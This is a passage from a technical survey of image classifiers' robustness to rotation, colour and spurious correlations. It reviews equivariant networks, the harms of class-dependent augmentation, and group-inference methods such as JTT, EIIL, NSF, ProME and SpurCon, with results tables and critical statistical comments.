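In both environments, x₁ therefore lies between 2 and 4 for label 1 and between −1 and 1 for label 0. An embedding that keeps only x₁ is independent of the environment given the label, and a cut-off at 1.5 makes no training errors. In the test, c lies between 0 and 2 for label 1, and x₁ equals c, so this cut-off classifies only a quarter of that class correctly. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers c and would separate the classes without error, but its distribution within each class differs between the training environments, so a penalty that aligns each class across environments would rule it out.

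This failure cannot occur if a program rotates every digit to every angle, because the mix of handwriting is then the same at each angle. It can occur when images at different angles come from different people or hospitals.

Estimated pairs helped less on real data. Mahajan and colleagues combined chest X-rays from three sources and shifted the healthy images downwards in training only, which made position a shortcut. MatchDG beat ERM by 3.1 points on one held-out source, but scored 1.9 and 0.2 points lower on the other two. With added pairs made by ordinary augmentation, it scored 9.2 points above ERM on the first source, 0.3 below on the second and 4.2 above on the third.

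### Networks with rotation symmetry built in

A developer can also build the symmetry into the network's layers. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) does this for quarter-turns in ConvNeXt, a standard convolutional network. Each layer applies its spatial filters in four orientations and stores a set of features for each. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn rotates the feature maps and shifts each set to the next orientation. The weights that mix the sets depend only on the difference between their orientations, so this holds in every layer. A network whose features change predictably when the image rotates is called *equivariant* to rotation.

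Whether an equivariant network ignores rotation depends on its classification head. Suppose one feature, averaged over the whole picture, has the values 3, 1, 0 and 2 in the four orientations. Rotating the picture by a quarter-turn changes them to 2, 3, 1 and 0. A head that averages the four values gets 1.5 both times, so its output is invariant, but a head with a separate weight for each orientation may give different outputs.

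Hölzl and colleagues compared both kinds of head with an ordinary network, training all from random weights on nine datasets. Like a plain average, their invariant head gives the same output when the image is rotated by quarter-turns, but it keeps more information. The table gives percentage accuracy on each dataset's usual validation images.

| Network | Mean of nine datasets | Aircraft | Scenes | Tissue |
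|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3 | 29.1 | 35.8 | 83.2 |
| Ordinary, with quarter-turn augmentation | 49.5 | 16.0 | 25.1 | 82.5 |
| Symmetric, invariant head | 62.5 | 48.6 | 27.7 | 84.4 |
| Symmetric, separate weights per orientation | 67.5 | 57.0 | 38.5 | 85.0 |

The network with the highest accuracy is not guaranteed to ignore rotation. When Hölzl and colleagues replaced the separate weights in its trained head with their average, its accuracy fell by 9.2 points, so it was using orientation to classify the pictures. The invariant head is equally accurate at all four quarter-turns, so its accuracies in the table are also its worst across those orientations. For the other rows, the table does not show how far accuracy falls when a picture is turned. Augmentation may look worse here than it would on rotated pictures, because three quarters of its training is on orientations that are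 rare in the validation data.

The benefit of built-in symmetry shrank by 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in training pictures, and the fitted line puts the benefit at zero at about 267,000 pictures. After pretraining on ImageNet, the ordinary network was 2.8 points ahead on average. A developer who starts from a pretrained encoder therefore has less reason to switch to a symmetric one, unless the test pictures are rotated.

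*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes a trend towards relaxing or dropping built-in symmetry, particularly in molecular modelling. It also mentions findings that augmentation can be more accurate than one form of built-in symmetry when data are scarce, the opposite of the pattern in the ConvNeXt experiments. The tutorial calls for more side-by-side comparisons, and *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes a fair way to run one on a synthetic task. The ordinary network trains on the same scenes as the symmetric one, but with new random rotations within an arc of 90, 180, 270 or 360 degrees. Varying the arc shows how much of the circle augmentation has to cover before the ordinary network matches the symmetric one.

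A network with built-in quarter-turn symmetry is not guaranteed to ignore a 45-degree turn, so tests need steps smaller than 90 degrees. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) measured accuracy every 15 degrees around the full circle on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The ordinary network lost a lot of accuracy on rotated pictures, although its training had included random turns of up to 30 degrees. *Equi-ViT* (2026) found that a network with built-in symmetry had steady accuracy across angles on tissue images. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) adds adjustable, partial symmetry to pretrained networks. In its ImageNet tests, accuracy generally fell as the range of angles widened.

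### Too much invariance

A 6 and a 9 look alike when their angles differ by 180 degrees. If the program rotates each digit by up to θ in either direction, two digits can differ by up to 2θ, so a 6 and a 9 can match exactly once θ reaches 90 degrees. Slanted handwriting can cause confusion at somewhat smaller values of θ. In the experiment by Matymov and colleagues, the digits rotated by 180 degrees did not cause this problem because 6 and 9 belonged to the same class.

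Even when orientation does not define the class, it can be useful evidence. In the ConvNeXt comparison, the invariant head scored 8.1 points below the ordinary network on scenes, although it was ahead on the other eight datasets. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that gradient descent on an equivariant network, with a loss that ignores rotation, reaches the same solution whether the training pictures are all upright or turned at random. Such a network therefore discards the information in the pictures' usual orientation, as augmentation does.

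To check whether a dataset has a usual orientation, Hölzl and colleagues trained a classifier to tell original pictures from randomly rotated ones. It was right 50.2% of the time on tissue, about the same as guessing, and 87.6% of the time on aircraft. A score near 50% suggests that a classifier can ignore rotation with little loss of accuracy. Pictures in a dataset with a high score have a recognisable orientation, but it may not help to separate the classes. The scores also did not predict where built-in symmetry helped most.

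Augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering it for particular classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained networks on ImageNet with random crops of varying strength. Average accuracy rose with stronger crops, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%. They also prove that if an alteration changes the true label of some training pictures, a network that fits all the altered pictures perfectly must have learned the wrong function. This happens, for example, when a 6 is turned upside down and still labelled 6.

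Part of the reported harm came from the labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with improved annotations that allow several correct labels per picture. For the 50 classes that strong crops had hurt most, the average drop in accuracy was 5% with the original labels and 1% with the new ones. With the new labels, the strongest crops gave the best result on "barn spider".

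The remaining harm arose partly because crops made some classes overlap. A tight crop of a car can look like a picture of a wheel, so the network learns to call wheels cars. The remedy is to crop cars less, even though wheels are the class that loses accuracy. Adjusting the crops this way raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the harm as the increase in the gap between the best and worst class accuracies, and proposes a method that reduces it.

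These experiments mostly concern crops, but the overlap between 6 and 9 follows the same pattern. Turning only the 6s too far would reduce accuracy on the 9s. However, giving each class its own range of angles can create a new shortcut. If a program turns every digit except 6 and 9 around the full circle, a steep angle becomes evidence against those two digits, and the classifier may misread a 6 that really is at a steep angle. Using one safe range for all classes avoids this.

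### How recent vision models handle rotated pictures

Large general-purpose models are not reliably invariant to rotation either. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two pictures and asked whether one was a rotated copy of the other. The table shows how often two models, both since superseded, recognised a true rotation.

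| Pictures | GPT-5.2 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Sketches of objects | 84.8 | 73.2 |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70.2 | 55.1 |
| Handwritten English letters | 39.1 | 37.0 |

The photographs and sketches were rotated by quarter-turns and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, so some of the difference may come from the angles. The results also combine all the angles, so they do not show how models did at the worst one. Models did better when asked whether the pictures showed the same object, so the wording of the question explains part of the failure. Qiu and colleagues also compared embeddings directly. In every image encoder they tested, the similarity between a character and its rotated copy fell as the angle grew.

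*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify how far a photograph had been turned. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised upright pictures but could not reliably tell 90 degrees from 270. Identifying the rotation is a different skill from classifying a picture correctly at any angle, and a perfectly invariant encoder would fail this test. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) uses pictures that can change meaning when turned upside down. Models could read the turned version when they saw it but failed to predict it from the original.

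A small classifier fitted to a frozen encoder using only upright photographs can fail on rotated ones, even if the pretrained encoder is strong. *What DINO saw* (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the features of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, to label each region of a photograph. It scored the classifier by the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.762 on upright photographs to 0.456 on photographs turned 90 degrees, even though the experimenters turned the features back before classifying them.

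## Training when the nuisance is not labelled

Many image datasets label what each picture shows but not its background, its lighting or the equipment in view. Correct-N-Contrast cannot form its pairs from such data, because its positives must differ from the anchor in the spurious attribute and its negatives must share it. The invariance penalties cannot be applied, because there are no labelled environments to compare. Worst-group accuracy cannot be measured either, because that requires counting the correct predictions in each group.

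Inferring the missing labels matters less for colour and rotation than for a nuisance such as a chest tube in an X-ray, because a program can randomise colour and rotation without knowing their original values.

Inferred group labels can replace true ones in the training set, but not in the test set, where errors in the labels would distort worst-group accuracy. Most methods also need true group labels in the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found these validation labels essential for tuning their method and related ones. Labelling the validation set still requires far fewer labels than labelling the training set. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and 4,795 training images, and CelebA has 19,867 and 162,770.

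### Errors of a first model

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the mistakes of an ordinary model to find the rare groups.

1. Train a classifier with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training pictures that it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
3. Train a new classifier with ERM on data in which each picture from the error set appears λ_up times and every other picture once.

JTT assumes that the first model relies on the shortcut and therefore mostly misclassifies examples where the shortcut fails. Across four image and text datasets, JTT's worst-group accuracy was on average 16.2 points higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO, which needs group labels for every training example.

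If the first model trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the error set becomes nearly empty. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) lists this overfitting as a weakness of JTT. If the first model does not use the shortcut, the error set contains hard pictures from every group. A developer can check for this by labelling the attribute by hand in a sample of the error set. The background conflicts with the label in 5% of Waterbirds training pictures, so if the share in the sample is about the same, the rare groups are no more common in the error set than in the training data.

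Wrong class labels cause a more serious failure. Suppose the first model uses only the background, and 10% of the labels in the cow example are wrong. Of the 450 cows on grass, 45 are then labelled "camel". The first model predicts "cow" for them, so they enter the error set along with the 45 correctly labelled camels on grass. The same happens on sand, so half of the error set has wrong labels.

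With λ_up = 20, the 405 correctly labelled cows on grass count once each, while the 45 mislabelled ones count as 900. The second model then gets a lower loss by calling a cow on grass a camel. If η is the share of wrong labels, this happens once λ_up exceeds (1 − η)/η, which is 9 at 10% noise and 99 at 1%. Such weights are within the usual range; Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, searched values from 1 to about 316 when they tuned JTT. If accuracy on the common groups falls as λ_up rises, that is a sign of this problem.

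Learning from Failure (LfF), an earlier method, trains its two models at the same time. Its first model uses a loss that emphasises examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. The second model weights each example by

log p_B / (log p_B + log p_D)

where p_B and p_D are the probabilities that the first and second models give to the correct class. If p_D is 0.5, the weight is 0.77 when p_B is 0.1 and 0.13 when p_B is 0.9. On two-class coloured digits, Park and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 4.1% for LfF, 30.9% for ERM and 65.2% for JTT.

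### Environments where an invariance condition fails

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) infers environments instead of an error set. Its method, EIIL, searches for the division of the training data that most strongly violates the IRM condition.

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
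3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or Group DRO.

For a two-class model with a single output, we can derive the result of step 2 directly. Let p be the probability that the reference model gives to an example's label, and s = log(p/(1 − p)). Scaling up the output changes the loss on that example at a rate of −s(1 − p), which is negative if the prediction is right and positive if it is wrong. The penalty is therefore largest when one environment holds all the right predictions and the other all the wrong ones. If the reference model gives probability 0.85 to the label that the colour indicates, the rate is −0.26 on digits whose colour matches their label and +1.47 on the rest. These rates average to zero over the pooled data, where 85% of digits match.

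On Colored MNIST, this gives one environment in which colour always agrees with the label and one in which it never does. These differ much more than the original environments, where colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, so inferred environments can work better than the supplied ones. Creager and colleagues found that IRM had higher test accuracy with the inferred environments.

The method can also remove the wrong feature. If the reference model relies on shape instead of colour, its errors on Colored MNIST are the digits with flipped labels. Shape then always agrees with the label in one inferred environment and never in the other, while colour agrees 85% of the time in both. Invariant training would treat colour as the stable feature and discard shape. Creager and colleagues state that the method depends on a reference model that uses the shortcut. If the model uses a mixture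 of features, as on Waterbirds, the inferred environments may still help, but this is not guaranteed.

Park and colleagues tested how much the second stage depends on correct environments. Their method, SCER, calculates the mean embedding of each group and uses these means to define two directions. The *spurious direction* is the average difference between groups of the same class, and the *core direction* is the average difference between classes that share an attribute value. A penalty pushes the classifier's weights away from the spurious direction and towards the core direction.

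The paper's theory assumes that embeddings in each group follow normal distributions with the same covariance. If C and S measure how strongly the classifier responds to the class direction and the nuisance direction, the error is Φ(−(C + S)/2) on the common groups and Φ((S − C)/2) on the rare ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With C = 4 and S = 2, the errors are 0.1% and 16%. Reducing S to zero while C stays at 4 makes both errors 2.3%.

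SCER's main results use group labels in training. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. On digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time, it reached 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for Group DRO. On Colored MNIST, Park and colleagues then replaced the group labels with environments from EIIL. The table gives test accuracy.

| Second stage | Over 95% of inferred environments correct (%) | About 70% correct (%) |
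|---|---|---|
| IRM | 58.5 | 53.7 |
| Group DRO | 68.2 | 54.6 |
| SCER | 72.6 | 65.1 |

IRM with the supplied environments scored 54.8%, so at 70% correctness the inferred environments no longer helped IRM. Group DRO lost 13.6 points and SCER lost 7.5. Results varied by up to seven points between runs.

### Clusters and distances in the embedding space

If the shortcut is strong, pictures that lack it may lie far from the rest of their class in the embedding space. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents NSF, a five-step method that uses this distance to find the rare groups.

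1. Train an ERM model, freeze its encoder and compute the mean embedding of each class.
2. Within each class, separate the examples closer to another class's mean from those closest to their own.
3. Average the means of the two parts with equal weight. This estimates where the centre of the class would be if the shortcut were balanced.
4. Learn a scale and shift for each embedding coordinate that moves all examples towards the corrected centre of their class.
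5. Refit the classifier on equal numbers from the two parts.

Li and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the real feature has size 1, and the shortcut has size B and agrees with the label with probability ρ. They prove that step 2 separates the groups exactly in this model if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. B must exceed 1.05 at ρ = 0.95 and 2.24 at ρ = 0.6, so a weakly correlated shortcut has to be much larger than the real feature. NSF cannot correct a class if none of its examples lie closer to another class's mean. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weak shortcuts.

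NSF had a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA, without group labels in training or validation. When Li and colleagues replaced the inferred groups with random ones, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 74.0%, close to ERM's 72.6%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, NSF reached 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for ERM, 60.4% for JTT and 74.5% for Group DRO.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines distances to class means with an invariance penalty. After a short period of ordinary training, they compute each example's *margin*, which is its cosine similarity to the mean of its own class minus its similarity to the mean of the other class. They split the training set at the median margin and continue training with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties on the two halves. Finally, they freeze several saved versions of the encoder, refit a linear classifier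 on each using group-labelled validation data, and keep the best pair of encoder and classifier.

The median split cannot isolate a small group. On Waterbirds, where 5% of the training pictures conflict with the shortcut, a perfect ordering would put all of these pictures in the low-margin half, but they would still make up only 10% of it. The actual split identified conflicting pictures with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, close to the highest possible value of 0.76.

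ProME's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The average, 87.0%, was 3.1 points above that of the best earlier method with the same access to labels, although the earlier results came from papers with different set-ups. The next table shows how much the inferred environments contributed on Waterbirds in matched runs with three seeds.

| Version of ProME | Worst group before refitting (%) | After refitting (%) |
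|---|---|---|
| Split by margin, with penalty | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Split by margin, no penalty | 73.0 | 90.7 |
| Split by margin from a separate, frozen model | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| Split by loss, with penalty | 81.2 | 91.6 |

The penalty raised worst-group accuracy by about six points before refitting and made no measurable difference afterwards. On CivilComments, refitting also reduced the spread between versions from 10.0 points to 0.3. The validation labels therefore matter more than the environments here. When Wang and colleagues refitted the classifier on group-balanced training data instead of validation data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% rather than 92.5%. The training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land, and the encoder has already seen them.

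### Prototypes from a few expert labels

SpurCon, the method of Nadir and colleagues, asks an expert to label a few pictures instead of relying on a model's mistakes.

1. The expert picks 10 pictures from each group, or 40 in total for two classes and two attribute values.
2. A frozen, pretrained encoder computes their embeddings. The average for each attribute value is its *prototype*.
3. Every other training and validation picture gets the attribute value whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to its embedding.
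4. A small network on top of the frozen encoder trains with a weighted contrastive loss.
5. A logistic regression learns the classes from the network's output.

Choosing equal numbers from each class largely cancels out the difference between the classes, so the prototypes differ mainly in background. If the expert labelled random Waterbirds pictures instead, nearly all those with land backgrounds would show landbirds, and the prototypes would differ in bird as well as background.

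The method assumes that the frozen encoder represents the attribute clearly. The area under the ROC curve for the inferred attribute was 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% for medical devices on CheXpert, but only 80.9% for rulers on ISIC 2020. A developer can detect a weak encoder by labelling a few more pictures and comparing those labels with the inferred values.

The contrastive loss divides the positives into three sets. It also uses each picture's identity, which is the patient in medical data and the species in Waterbirds.

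- Pictures with the anchor's class and identity but a different attribute value have weight 4.
- Pictures with the same class, identity and attribute value have weight 2.
- Pictures with the same class but another identity have weight 1.

For an anchor i, the loss is

L_i = −Σ_k (α_k/|P_k(i)|) Σ_{p∈P_k(i)} ℓ_ip

where P_k(i) is the k-th set, α_k is its weight and ℓ_ip is the logarithm that SupCon computes for each positive pair. Because the loss divides by the size of each set, a pair in a small set counts for more. If the sets contain 2, 10 and 50 pictures, each pair has a weight of 2, 0.2 and 0.02 respectively. A batch without any pictures in the first set loses the strongest pull against the attribute, so on Waterbirds the batches favour pictures that share an identity. On the medical data, they contain pictures from all groups instead.

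Nadir and colleagues tested the weights on synthetic pictures with one or two holes and a striped or dotted background, using true attribute labels. Worst-group accuracy was 61.2% with SupCon, 60.3% with equal weights, 78.5% with extra weight on the first set alone and 80.7% with weights that decreased from set to set. The exact values made little difference on ISIC 2020 validation data, where weights of 4, 2 and 1 gave 67.5% and weights of 50,000, 2 and 1 gave 67.7%.

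The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets, with the spread over five seeds. "Reweighted" means that groups that are rare according to the inferred labels get more weight. Deep feature reweighting refits only the last layer of a network. Contrastive adapters, an earlier method, train a small network on frozen embeddings.

| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CheXpert (%) | ISIC 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
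| Logistic regression | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Reweighted logistic regression | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| JTT | 84.5 ± 3.0 | 57.3 ± 4.6 | 51.0 ± 2.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 82.2 ± 1.1 | 58.6 ± 1.2 | 26.9 ± 2.6 |
| Contrastive adapters | 77.7 ± 4.8 | 50.8 ± 3.1 | 24.6 ± 5.5 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 73.0 ± 0.6 | 65.0 ± 3.8 |

The most useful baseline for SpurCon is the reweighted logistic regression, which uses the same frozen features and inferred attributes. On Waterbirds, the logistic regression reached 79.4%, slightly above the contrastive adapters' 77.7%, although their spread of 4.8 points makes that order uncertain. SpurCon reached 87.1%, so a contrastive loss can improve on simple reweighting, but SpurCon also used each bird's species, which the logistic regression did not. On CheXpert, SpurCon's gain over the logistic regression was 2.0 points, but the smallest test groups have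 416 pictures, so the standard error of SpurCon's figure is about 2.2 points.

The comparisons with JTT and deep feature reweighting reflect differences in encoder as well as method. Those two methods started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. SpurCon used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, for the birds and a biomedical version of CLIP for the medical images. The contrastive adapters used ordinary CLIP on all three datasets, which may explain part of their low scores on medical images.

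On ISIC 2020, the reweighted logistic regression's worst-group accuracy of 58.6% corresponds to 366 correct classifications among the test set's 625 benign lesions with rulers. No whole number of correct classifications in either malignant group gives that percentage, and the average accuracy of 74.8% is too high for the worst group to be the large benign group without rulers. The unweighted classifier failed by missing malignant lesions, whereas the reweighted one appears to fail by classifying benign lesions with rulers as malignant.

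### How wrong attributes contaminate the pairs

Even a small share of wrong attributes can ruin the pairs, because the common groups are so much larger than the rare ones. Suppose a class has 950 pictures in its usual colour and 50 in the other, and the inferred colour is wrong for a random 10%. Of the 140 pictures inferred to have the unusual colour, 45 have it and 95 do not. If an anchor in the usual colour draws its positives from these 140, as in Correct-N-Contrast, only 32% of them differ from it in colour. Similarly, only 32% of the negatives inferred to share the anchor's colour do share it.

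Contamination weakens the loss's penalty for encoding colour, and enough of it can make the loss favour encoding colour. The next table again compares a colour-only encoder with a constant one, using one positive, one negative and a temperature of 0.5. It covers anchors in the usual colour whose own attribute is correct. The constant encoder's loss is always 0.69.

| Wrong attributes | Positives that really differ in colour | Loss of the colour-only encoder |
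|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.02 |
| 1% | 84% | 3.02 |
| 5% | 50% | 1.36 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.73 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.33 |

At an error rate of 10% in the inferred attributes, the loss is almost the same for an encoder that represents only colour as for one that represents nothing. At 20%, it is lower for the encoder that represents colour. The problem is worse for anchors whose own attribute is wrong. If an anchor has the usual colour but is inferred to have an unusual one, more than 99% of its positives share its colour, even at an error rate of 10%. The method tolerates fewer errors when the original correlation is stronger. This is consistent with the large drop in Correct-N-Contrast's accuracy when 10% of the attribute labels on coloured digits were random.

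Nadir and colleagues tested this on ISIC 2020 by corrupting labels either before or after the prototype step. SpurCon's worst-group accuracy was 65.0% when no labels were corrupted.

| Added errors | In the expert's labels (%) | In the inferred labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 60.8 |
| 20% | 58.9 | 54.7 |

Errors by the expert do less harm because the prototypes average over 20 pictures. If 20% of the pictures used for each prototype have the other value, the two prototypes move closer together, but the direction between them stays roughly the same. With 20% errors in the inferred labels, SpurCon scored below the 58.6% that the reweighted logistic regression reached without added errors. SpurCon's average accuracy hardly changed, falling from 80.3% to 80.0%.

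### Self-supervised pretraining

A frozen encoder may have learned the shortcut during self-supervised pretraining, before anyone chose a classification task. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether cropping and the other alterations used to create two views of each image disturb the class more than the spurious attribute.

They trained a classifier to tell two groups apart and measured its error on altered pictures. A high error means that the alterations often make the groups hard to distinguish. Errors were higher for groups that differed only in class than for groups that differed only in attribute. For example, after alteration, landbirds and waterbirds on the same background were harder to tell apart than the same type of bird on different backgrounds. Training on the altered pictures therefore favours embeddings that keep the background.

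Hamidieh and colleagues also proposed a remedy, LateTVG, which needs no group or class labels during pretraining. One view of each image passes through the normal encoder, and the other through a copy in which the smallest weights in the last layers are set to zero. Training pulls the two embeddings together. The method assumes that this pruning changes the shortcut more than the features that define the class. The table gives the classifiers' errors and then worst-group accuracy for SimSiam, a standard self-supervised method, with and without LateTVG. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors.

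| Dataset | Error, groups differ in class (%) | Error, groups differ in attribute (%) | SimSiam, worst group (%) | With LateTVG, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 77.5 | 83.1 |
| Coloured digits | 31.6 | 8.3 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 42.3 | 79.6 |
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 48.3 | 56.3 |

The final linear classifier in these tests was trained on equal numbers of pictures from each group, but this did not make up for what had been lost in pretraining. Balancing the pretraining data by repeating pictures from rare groups did not help reliably either. It raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 5.3 on the coloured digits and by 19.4 on a version of CIFAR-10 with an added shortcut.

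LateTVG raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but only to 56.3%. Hamidieh and colleagues trained these encoders from random weights on each dataset, so the small number of pictures may partly explain the low figure. When they repeated the group comparison on the Waterbirds embeddings, the error in telling classes apart on the same background was 44.9% without LateTVG and 44.6% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The encoder had therefore learned little about the birds, with or without LateTVG.

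## Experiments that shift rotation and colour together

Test images can differ from training images in both colour and angle, and the two shifts can interact. For example, a network that often misclassifies tilted digits may rely more on the digit's colour, so accuracy under both shifts can be lower than the results for each shift alone suggest.

### Separating known and unknown nuisances

Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors*, treated colour as a known nuisance and rotation as an unknown one. They trained on MNIST digits in six colours, on backgrounds in three other colours, rotated by 0, ±22.5 and ±45 degrees. They tested on three new background colours and rotations of ±65 and ±75 degrees. They describe no link between colour and label, so the experiment tests how well a network handles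 unseen background colours and angles, not whether it can unlearn a shortcut.

Their model is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached. The encoder gives each coordinate of the embedding a mean and a variance, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. The embedding has three parts:

- the predictive part, which should identify the digit and is the classifier's only input;
- the known-nuisance part, which should hold the colours;
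- the unknown-nuisance part, which should hold everything else, such as the angle and the handwriting.

Training finds the coordinates for the known nuisances using pairs of pictures that differ in k recorded factors. The model receives k, but not which factors differ or their values.

1. Encode both pictures.
2. Find the k nuisance coordinates whose distributions differ most between the two.
3. Exchange all the other nuisance coordinates, decode the results, and penalise any change in the rebuilt pictures.

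If two pictures differ only in background colour, one coordinate must encode that difference, because swapping the other coordinates between them must change nothing. This works less well if the pictures also differ in an unrecorded factor such as rotation, because the coordinate that differs most could then encode the angle instead of the colour.

Some hint of this kind is necessary because the pictures alone cannot show which coordinates keep colour separate from angle. If two coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates with the same properties, each a mixture of the old ones.

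Another penalty moves the angle out of the predictive part. The model replaces the predictive part of each picture with its class average, decodes the picture again, and is penalised for any change in the output. Anything that distinguishes one picture of a 4 from another, including its unlabelled angle, must then come from the nuisance parts.

The supervised contrastive loss acts only on the predictive part. It selects positives by class alone, which gave little benefit on Waterbirds but should work better here because colour and angle vary freely within each class. If the program is equally likely to pick each colour and each angle, two pictures of the same digit differ in background colour two thirds of the time and in angle four fifths of the time. With the 95% link between colour and class considered earlier, they differed in colour only 9.5% of the time.

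### Results at each angle

The table gives average accuracy followed by worst accuracy, in per cent. The plain network is a VGG16, a standard convolutional network. VFAE (variational fair autoencoder) and CVIB (conditional variational information bottleneck) are earlier methods that need nuisance labels.

| Method | −75° | −65° | +65° | +75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 77.0 / 62.3 | 89.7 / 77.5 | 85.8 / 65.8 | 68.3 / 49.9 |
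| VFAE | 72.2 / 58.9 | 85.8 / 74.4 | 84.1 / 64.6 | 71.7 / 48.0 |
| CVIB | 76.1 / 59.2 | 88.6 / 79.1 | 85.6 / 68.8 | 72.2 / 53.4 |
| Proposed model | 81.0 / 75.3 | 90.8 / 85.7 | 87.3 / 82.3 | 73.2 / 63.3 |

The proposed model's gains were larger on worst accuracy than on average accuracy. Over the four angles, it beat the plain network by a mean of 12.8 points on worst accuracy and 2.9 points on average accuracy. At +75 degrees, its worst accuracy was 9.9 points higher than CVIB's, but its average accuracy was 1.0 point higher, which is less than either method's reported spread.

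VFAE seems to show the opposite pattern at +75 degrees, with average accuracy 3.4 points above the plain network's and worst-group accuracy 1.9 points below. The worst-group loss could be noise, because the reported spreads of the two accuracies, 4.6 and 3.8 points, combine to 6.0 points for their difference (the square root of the sum of the squares). The average gain is only slightly larger than its own combined spread of 2.6 points. VFAE's worst-group accuracy was also below the plain network's at the other three angles, but the four results are not independent evidence if they came from the same trained networks. The data support the conclusion that VFAE did not help the worst group, but are not enough to conclude that it harmed it.

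By the same calculation, the proposed model's 13.4-point gain in worst accuracy at +75 degrees is about 2.5 times the combined spread. Zhu and colleagues do not state how many runs they made or whether the spreads are standard deviations or standard errors, so a formal test is not possible.

They also do not define the groups used to calculate "worst accuracy". They cite Sagawa and colleagues for the measure, but the groups could be the three backgrounds, the ten digits or the thirty combinations of the two. Because the minimum depends on the number of groups, the 63.3% cannot be compared with worst-group accuracies from other studies. Comparisons within the table are still fair if every method used the same groups.

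The proposed model is still sensitive to rotation. Increasing the angle from +65 to +75 degrees lowered its worst accuracy by 19 points and its average by 14. In Zhu and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the predictive part has no visible grouping by angle, but such a plot is weaker evidence than a probe. At 75 degrees, the plain network scored 8.7 points lower on average when images were rotated in one direction than in the other, so a single figure for 75 degrees would hide part of the failure.

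On a version of the data with new colours but no rotation, the plain network's average accuracy was 95.1% and its worst accuracy 66.2%, compared with 98.0% and 90.4% for the proposed model. The plain network's worst accuracy was about the same when the digits were also turned 65 degrees, which suggests that colour caused much of the failure at that angle. However, the two results come from different networks trained on different data, and the study reports no accuracy for steeply rotated digits in familiar colours, so it cannot show what rotation added.

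The large gains also occur only on the coloured digits. Zhu and colleagues tested new object colours on two sets of images of three-dimensional objects, where the plain network's worst accuracy was 96.9% and 87.9%. The proposed model raised these by 0.7 and 1.3 points.

### Training the two losses jointly or separately

The full objective is the sum of the cross-entropy, the autoencoder's own loss, the penalty on exchanged coordinates, the contrastive loss and the penalty on class averages. Minimising this sum directly did not reliably work well, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that the cross-entropy and the contrastive loss conflicted. They therefore trained the classifier with cross-entropy and the rest of the model with the other losses. The table compares the training schemes on digits rotated by 65 degrees.

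| Training scheme | Average (%) | Worst (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no contrastive loss | 82.1 | 65.3 |
| Both losses, trained jointly | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| Both losses, classifier and encoder trained separately | 87.3 | 82.3 |

Adding the contrastive loss to joint training raised worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points. Training the classifier separately raised it by another 14.5 points. The table gives no spreads, but 2.5 points is no larger than the spreads reported elsewhere in the study, so the contrastive loss may not have helped in joint training.

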